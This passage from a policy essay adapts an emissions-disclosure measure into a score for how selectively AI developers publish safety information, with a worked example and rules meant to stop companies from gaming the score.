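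Withholding some safety information protects the public. Publishing a way around a model's safeguards could help someone misuse it, while no one can use a factory's sulfur emissions figures to pollute. An omission from a safety report is therefore weaker evidence of deception than a pollutant missing from an emissions report. Evaluators who can say publicly whether a redaction was justified, as METR can at Anthropic, can help readers tell whether a developer is protecting the public or deceiving it.

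### A selective disclosure score for safety reports

Marquis and Toffel's measure could be adapted despite these problems:

score = share of relevant safety items published − share of total importance that those items carry.

The items might include results of tests for dangerous abilities, known monitoring failures, serious incidents, internal use of unreleased models, and departures from the company's own framework. As with the original, a higher score would mean more selective disclosure.

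Suppose the list has 20 items and a developer publishes 14. If experts judge that the 6 missing items account for 60% of the total importance, the score is 0.70 − 0.40 = +0.30, the same as for the railroad that left out its most damaging pollutants. If they judge that the missing items account for only 20%, the score is 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10. The developer publishes the same report in both cases, so whether it looks selective depends entirely on the experts' weights.

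Trucost could weight pollutants by price, but no comparable prices exist for safety, so experts would have to choose the weights, and they would disagree. Publishing the range of scores that different experts' weights produce would be more honest than averaging them into one score. The experts should also set their weights before the reports come out, so that nobody can adjust them to favor a particular company.

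The scoring rules also need to specify in advance which models the list covers. If it covers only released models, a developer could score well while disclosing nothing about the more capable ones it uses internally. The rules must also specify how to treat an item that a developer redacts but an evaluator has seen. One solution is to calculate two scores, one based on what the public can read and one based on what evaluators can confirm. The difference between them would show how much the result depends on trusting the evaluators.

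The scoring rules must also distinguish a result that a developer withholds from a test it never ran, or developers could still excuse missing results by claiming ignorance. The rules could require developers to mark every item in a report as published, withheld or not tested, and have an evaluator check the answers. Developers would also have to lose credit for leaving important tests undone. Otherwise, the safest way to get a good score would be to run only the tests they expect to pass.
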